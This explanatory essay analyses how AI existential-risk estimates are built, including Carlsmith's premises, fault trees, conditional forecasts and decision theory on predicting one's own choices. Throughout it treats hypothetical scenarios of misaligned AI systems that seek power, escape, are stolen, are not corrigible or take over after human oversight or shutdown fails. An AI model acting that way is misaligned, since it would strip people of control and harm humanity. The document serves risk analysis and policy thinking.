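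"AI Survival Stories" argues that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. The arithmetic requires less confidence than this suggests. Someone who gave each of the four barriers a 68% chance of preventing destruction would put the risk at about 1%, and 68% is not an extreme answer. But 68% is harder to defend for the later barriers, because each estimate assumes that the earlier barriers have failed. The last estimate is the chance that oversight works in a world where AI has become extremely powerful, nobody has managed to ban it, and alignment has failed.

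The philosophers are particularly pessimistic about oversight. Most safety methods depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up if people have to rely on these methods repeatedly. AI may help make other AI safer, but the philosophers expect periods when a new ability appears before anyone knows how to control it. If oversight did work, developers would be tempted to build more powerful systems until it stopped working.

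The philosophers' time frame makes this argument much stronger, because they want humanity to survive for a few thousand years. An even chance of surviving for 2,000 years requires a yearly risk below about 0.035%, while an even chance of surviving for 40 years requires one below about 1.7%. Oversight that falls far short of what the philosophers need could therefore be adequate for Carlsmith's deadline. The philosophers' definition of destruction is also narrower than his idea of disempowerment. It includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AI rules politically and leaves people a good deal of personal freedom.

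Success at one barrier can also weaken another. In one of their examples, a system in 2030 could destroy a small city, but safety technology stops it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody restricts AI research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, people might have banned the research in time. They don't conclude that anyone should cause accidents, and they note that preventing any particular accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban. They want people to be ready to use accidents and near misses to argue for restrictions.

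It is uncertain how much an accident would help. Small accidents are likely but seldom lead to bans, and those large enough to change policy are rarer. For an accident to lead to a ban, people must also see that AI was responsible and that a minor adjustment would not have prevented it. The philosophers note that air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars more than a million, yet countries have not systematically banned cars or polluting devices. In none of their examples has learning from a disaster restrained a technology for anything like a thousand years.

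Leonard Dung, who commented on the paper, argued that humanity might also survive in ways the paper doesn't list. For example, aligned AI systems might hold misaligned ones in check even if people could not. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted this as a fifth survival story and agreed that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but they doubted that it overestimates the risk by much. They compared it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, since these obvious reasons probably cover most of the cases in which the friend would stay away.

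The fifth story has its own difficulties. Suppose half the superintelligent systems are aligned. If they bargain peacefully with the other half, humanity might survive with about half the world's resources, which most people would prefer to an even chance of getting everything or nothing. But the systems might fight, the misaligned ones might easily destroy humanity even with aligned ones present, or safety measures might leave the aligned ones weaker. The philosophers could not say whether people would be safer with many superintelligent systems or with one.

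Carlsmith's product of 5% is too low because it leaves out some routes to catastrophe. The philosophers' product of 66% leaves out some routes to survival, so it is too high. This doesn't mean that the true probability lies between them, because the figures are for different outcomes over very different periods, and the 66% assumes the views of a hypothetical pessimist.

### Combining the failures

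Engineers' fault trees use *AND gates*, where every condition below the gate must hold, and *OR gates*, where any one is enough. Real disasters usually involve both kinds of structure.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a formula that combines the two:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that AI powerful enough to transform the economy arrives, and p₂ is the probability that it takes over if it does. Humanity escapes doom after a takeover only if the AI is both well aligned and *corrigible* (accepts correction). p₃ is the probability that the AI is not well aligned, and p₄ is the probability that it is not corrigible. If both are 50%, three-quarters of takeovers end in doom, because either failure is enough to cause it.

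In Carlsmith's argument, misalignment leads to catastrophe only if correction also fails. If misalignment and failed correction each had a 50% chance, both would happen a quarter of the time. The formula gives a different result because it puts the takeover first. By the time alignment matters, people have already lost control, and their future depends on what the AI is like. Carlsmith puts the attempt at correction before the takeover, so people still have a chance to prevent it.

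A small invented fault tree can include the human failures more fully. Suppose a misaligned system can gain influence because somebody deploys it (40%), because it escapes (10%), or because somebody steals and uses it (10%). An OR gate connects these routes, because any one of them is enough. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 51%. Three organisations then try to stop the system. Each has to notice the problem, agree on a response and carry it out, with an 80% chance of success at each step, so each organisation fails about 49% of the time. An AND gate connects their failures, because a takeover requires all three to fail. The chance that all three fail is about 12%, which makes the overall chance of a takeover about 6%.

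If the system's developers were careful enough never to deploy it, the risk would fall only to about 2.2%, since the system could still escape or be stolen. If all three organisations relied on the same warning system, so that they all noticed the problem or all missed it, the risk would rise to about 12%. Using a single figure for each premise would hide both effects.

### Structure and numbers

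Soares disagrees with Carlsmith mostly about the numbers. He got 77% using Carlsmith's own three-premise structure, and he expected other routes to add only a little more. Lifland's estimate is 35% to 40%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%, and 25 points of that gap arise within the six premises, although his objection sounds more structural.

Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith have a more structural disagreement about correction. Aschenbrenner counts on more responders, so their estimates could differ by a factor of two even if they agreed on how reliable each responder is. Suppose they both thought that any one responder would fail 74% of the time. With three independent responders, the chance that all of them fail is about 40%, which is Carlsmith's estimate for premise 5. With five, it is about 22%, close to Aschenbrenner's 20%.

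## Giving a fixed probability to a human choice

Carlsmith's 40% and Aschenbrenner's 20% are forecasts of how other people will respond to dangerous systems. An outsider can reasonably make such a forecast, but a government deciding whether to shut a system down would be partly forecasting its own decision.

Suppose a government suspects that a widely used AI system is seeking power. If the government orders a shutdown at once, there is a 20% chance that people will lose control of the system anyway. If it waits for more evidence, the chance is 60%. In a diagram, the choice between acting and waiting is a *decision node*, usually drawn as a square. The outcome of each choice is a *chance node*, usually drawn as a circle, with probabilities attached.

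An observer who doesn't know what the government will do can treat the decision as another chance node. If the observer thinks the government is equally likely to act or wait, the overall chance of losing control is:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%

This 40% does not help the government decide, because it is not the risk of either option. If a shutdown would cost $100 billion and losing control would cost $1 trillion, the expected cost is $300 billion if the government acts and $600 billion if it waits. It should therefore act, and observers' belief that it might wait is no reason for it to wait.

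Premise 5 involves many governments and companies, and nobody decides for all of them. Each would model its own conduct as a decision node and everyone else's as chance nodes. For a small country with no AI industry, the 40% is almost entirely a forecast of what others will do. The American government or a leading developer controls more of the outcome, so it has less reason to treat the 40% as given.

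### Predicting one's own choice

Some philosophers go further and hold that people should not assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. They call this thesis "deliberation crowds out prediction". Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz do really generalize Savage's decision model*, argued that such probabilities play no part in a decision. The decision depends on what each act would lead to and how much the person would like the results, as in the government's comparison of $300 billion with $600 billion.

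Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, supports the thesis with an argument about a person who can choose either *a* or *b* and prefers *a*. Offered a bet that pays $1 if they choose *a*, they should be willing to pay any price up to $1, since they can choose *a* and collect the money. If the price a person will pay for a bet shows how probable they think the outcome is, this person must be certain of choosing *a*. But then *b* is no longer a serious possibility for them, and they have nothing left to decide. Levi avoids this result by refusing to assign probabilities to the options.

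His position is milder than the slogan. He thinks probabilities for one's own options are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, but he doesn't think having them is incoherent. He also accepts that people can predict their own conduct when they are not deliberating about it.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis that rational agents cannot assign probabilities to their options while deliberating. He argues that people who are deliberating are uncertain what they will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. They know how they have chosen in the past and can feel which way they are leaning, so they often have better evidence than the onlookers whose forecasts everyone accepts. He also denies that betting prices always reveal beliefs, because a bet can change how likely the event is. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if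 he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he might lie awake.

Another of his objections is that the thesis would also stop people from assigning probabilities to events they believe depend on their choices. If a man believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't assign a probability to her worrying without also assigning one to his going. Similarly, a government that accepts the 20% and 60% above can't put the overall risk at 40% without implying a 50% chance that it will order the shutdown. If the thesis were right, the government could have no overall estimate of the risk until it had decided. But its emergency planners would need one, since they have to prepare while ministers are still arguing. Hájek thinks the thesis is especially implausible for groups.

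Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, raised a different objection, that someone who doubted they would do *a* after accepting the bet might not want to pay so much for it. Levi replied that his argument concerns acts that are fully under the person's control. This makes the thesis less relevant to governments, because a minister can order a shutdown and find that the company resists or an agency carries out the order badly. Even on Levi's view, the minister can assign a probability to the shutdown happening once the order has gone out.

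The philosophical dispute continues. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) contends that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it, while Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a core of the thesis and trace some of the apparent disagreement to terminology. Hájek seems right that a government can have a probability for its own decision. Spohn's narrower point is the one that matters for using Carlsmith's estimate, because this probability still doesn't tell the government which option is better. (Hájek notes that some decision theories do use probabilities for acts, but they would not make waiting any cheaper here.)

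Both sides also allow predictions about choices further in the future. A government might expect its successors to give in to commercial pressure and therefore pass a law under which certain test results trigger an automatic shutdown. It would be treating its successors' decision as a chance node to make a better decision now.

### Three kinds of risk figure

Questions about "the risk from AI" can be asking for any of three quantities. They differ a great deal even in the simple example.

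| Quantity | Assumption about the government | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if people carry on as now | It keeps waiting | 60% |
| Risk given the expected response | It is equally likely to act or wait | 40% |
| Risk given a stated policy | It orders a shutdown | 20% |

Carlsmith's figures are of the second kind, because his 65% and 40% already allow for the chance that people will respond well. He does not estimate how much any particular policy would help. He says at the start that he is not addressing which interventions are available, and at the end that what to do about the risk is "a further question".

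The philosopher Toby Ord is more explicit about the human response in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020) reports that he puts the chance that humanity will not get through the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the same period at about 1 in 10. He writes that his estimates already include "the possibility that we get our act together" and that we take the risks very seriously, and that they would have been "substantially higher" if he had assumed business as usual.

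Ord compares humanity's situation to Russian roulette. He says we are heading towards a game with two bullets in the gun, but he expects us to remove one before pulling the trigger, and there may be time to remove the other. Two bullets in six chambers would be a risk of 1 in 3, so the response he expects roughly halves the total risk. The comparison covers all existential risks together, so we can't infer his business-as-usual estimate for AI by doubling his 1 in 10. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that his numbers are meant to show the right order of magnitude.

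Confusing these quantities can make a useful policy look weak. In the example, a shutdown lowers the risk from 60% to 20%, a reduction of 40 percentage points. An official who started from the observer's 40%, which already includes an even chance of a shutdown, would think the shutdown lowered the risk by only 20 points.

People can make the same mistake when they cite a low estimate as a reason not to act. Someone might put the risk of takeover at 1% because they are confident that governments will regulate AI strictly. That estimate is not an argument against strict regulation, because it assumes strict regulation will happen. A government that relaxed its plans after reading the estimate would undermine that assumption.

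### Forecasts that change the response

A forecast about human conduct can change what people do, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Suppose a respected forecaster publishes an estimate of the risk in the example, and a higher estimate makes the government more likely to order a shutdown.

| Published risk | Chance that the government acts | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 50% |
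| 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 75% | 30% |

Publishing a forecast can change the risk it estimates. Suppose a forecast of 60% would frighten the government into reducing the risk to 30%, and the forecaster might later look like an alarmist. A forecast of 20% would make people complacent, and the risk would rise to 50%. Only a forecast of 40% would still be right after the government had read it.

Sometimes no published probability would be correct. If the government acted only when the published risk was at least 50%, publishing 50% or more would lower the actual risk to 20%, and publishing anything less would leave it at 60%. A forecaster who knew exactly how the government makes decisions might still be unable to announce a correct probability. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses the related claim that we cannot always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information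 about the agent and the situation.

A forecast can also encourage the outcome it predicts. If every developer hears that its rivals will almost certainly deploy unsafe systems, each has less reason to hold back, so a forecast of 95% for premise 4 could help make that premise true. The effect of a pessimistic number depends on whether people see it as a warning they can act on or as a reason to give up. There is little evidence of how governments or companies have reacted to Carlsmith's numbers, and most have probably never considered his premise 5.

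Published estimates can also influence other forecasters. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises the possibility that people will anchor too strongly on Ord's numbers. Someone who would have given premise 5 a probability of 15% or 70% might move towards 40% after seeing Carlsmith's estimate. Several estimates close to his would then be weaker evidence that he was right than they appeared.

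Conditional forecasts mostly avoid the first of these problems. "The risk is 20% if you act and 60% if you wait" remains true whichever option the government chooses, as long as publishing it doesn't change how well each option would work.

### What a fixed number hides

In Carlsmith's product, halving the correction premise from 40% to 20% halves the total from 5.1% to 2.6%, and would do so whatever the other five numbers were. This makes better correction appear to reduce risk by the same proportion in every kind of world.

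In the two-worlds example, competent institutions make both human failures less likely. With Carlsmith's other figures, the total risk is about 0.8% in responsive worlds and 12.4% in unresponsive ones. The average, 6.6%, is the right estimate for somebody who doesn't know which kind of world they live in, but it isn't the risk in either kind.

Suppose a new inspection agency would halve the chance that correction fails. If it worked only in responsive worlds, perhaps because other governments ignored its findings, the average total would fall from 6.6% to 6.4%. If it worked only in unresponsive worlds, the average would fall to 3.5%. The first case may be more realistic, because the countries most willing to set up a good agency often need it least. A reform that made institutions responsive would lower the total much more, since it would make both premises less likely.

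The 40% also has to cover every speed of progress and every kind of warning, even though Carlsmith thinks rapid progress makes correction harder. Here is one invented set of probabilities for premise 5 that averages 40% if the four cases are equally likely.

| | Clear early warnings | Few warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 10% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 40% | 75% |

A reader who becomes convinced that progress is fast should raise their estimate to 57.5%, the average of the bottom row. If they then learn that there will also be clear warnings, they should return to 40%. Another forecaster could start from the same 40% but think that speed makes no difference, so the single number doesn't show how either person should respond to new evidence.

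Both conditions also depend partly on people's choices. Governments could require companies to report incidents, and developers could agree to slow down. The table suggests how much such measures might help, which is more useful to a government than an average over everything it might do.

### Probabilities that depend on policy

An alternative to a fixed probability is to estimate the risk under each of several policies. According to *About FRI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's work includes conditional policy forecasts, which are meant to identify promising ways of dealing with global challenges.

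These forecasts are easy to misread because a policy may be a sign of good institutions as well as a cause of better outcomes. Suppose 80% of responsive worlds and 20% of unresponsive ones pass a law requiring outside audits, and the law has no effect on risk. The average risk is then about 3.1% in worlds with the law and 10.1% in worlds without it. Risk is more than two-thirds lower in worlds with the law only because worlds that were already safer are more likely to pass it.

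A forecaster asked for "the risk if the law passes" could correctly answer 3.1%. But a legislator wants to know how much passing the law would change the risk in their own world, and it would not change it at all. Questions for decision-makers therefore have to ask what would happen if somebody adopted the policy while the world's institutions otherwise started out the same. This is harder to estimate because forecasters have to imagine a careless government passing a careful law.

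### Linked models and conditional trees

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, which David Manheim introduced online in 2021, maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about AI risk and the connections between them. In a linked model like this, an assumption about the speed of progress can change the estimates of both how hard alignment is and how much time people have to correct failures. A forecaster using Carlsmith's list of premises has to make both adjustments mentally.

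In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to identify which future events should change people's minds. A conditional tree is a simplified *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events linked to it. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three highly skilled generalist forecasters. They looked for questions with a high *value of information*, meaning the answer would be expected to change a person's forecast substantially. They found initial evidence that structured interviews produce more informative questions than the usual methods.

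Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), on a public forecasting site, invites people to answer the "ultimate question" of whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, along with four of the most informative nearer-term questions. It then asks for pairs of forecasts on the ultimate question, one assuming a nearer-term event happens and one assuming it does not.

Two of the nearer-term questions are about human responses. The first is whether people will shut down an AI system before 2050 because it shows power-seeking behaviour, and the second is whether there will be an AI catastrophe followed by an insufficient response. A shutdown could move a forecast in either direction, since it would be evidence both that AI systems seek power and that people stop them when they do. Premise 5 already assumes power-seeking, so a shutdown would mainly be a reason to lower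 the probability of that premise.

Two conditional probabilities can give the same overall estimate as a single number. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that people will shut down a profitable system for seeking power before any very large disaster. The forecaster gives premise 5 a 25% probability if they shut it down and 55% if they don't. The average is again 40%, but readers can also see which event would change the forecaster's estimate and by how much. The institute's ultimate question is about near-extinction, so its answers can't simply replace Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment.

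More recent estimates also separate out human responses, as Bentham's Bulldog did with near-misses and "AI Survival Stories" did with bans and oversight. This improves on a single premise about correction, because a reader can doubt that governments will ban anything but still trust engineers to detect dangerous systems. However, these estimates still give each human response a fixed probability. A government considering a ban would have to replace the probability of a ban with its two options, to ban or not to ban, and then ask whether the other probabilities would stay the same.

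### In defence of the single number

More detailed models need more numbers, and there is little evidence for any of them. Multiplying the two human premises takes two probabilities. The two-worlds version takes five: the share of responsive worlds and a pair of failure probabilities for each kind of world. Each additional yes-or-no factor doubles the number of cases, and the modeler has to guess the risk in each. A reader might trust such a model more than Carlsmith's 40% only because its guesses are harder to notice.

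Carlsmith gave a simple estimate partly because it is easy to dispute. The essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that correcting a flawed model is much easier than creating one, and suggests taking another person's way of dividing up a problem and filling in one's own probabilities. Carlsmith's reviewers did this, and their answers showed that they disagreed more about correction than about deployment. The forecasting essay adds that people often disagree because they see the world differently, and a longer list of conditional questions may not help two people who would not have asked the same questions.

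Vague language about choice has drawbacks too. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) concludes that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable". It says the outcome depends partly on the decisions of governments and societies, and includes losing control of AI among the worst possibilities. This is a sensible thing to tell governments, which can influence the outcome, but it does very little to help a reader decide whether to worry more about AI or pandemics.

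Many people have to make that comparison but can't control what AI companies or large governments do. For example, a charity has to divide its money between causes, and a student has to choose a career. For them, the conduct of OpenAI or the American government is a chance node, so an estimate that includes the expected response is the right kind to use. Carlsmith observes that people's actions often express bets about the future even when they make no explicit forecast.

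An overall forecast is also easier to check than a conditional one. If someone predicts the risk under a strict international ban and no country adopts one, the prediction can't be tested. When a forecaster gives one figure for each of two opposite conditions, one of the figures will always be untestable, because only one condition can come true. A forecaster who also predicts what people will do can't answer every challenge with "it depends what people do". The observer in the shutdown example could publish a 20% risk if the government acts, a 60% risk if it waits, and an even chance of either. The government could then use the two conditional figures, and everyone else could use the overall risk of 40%.
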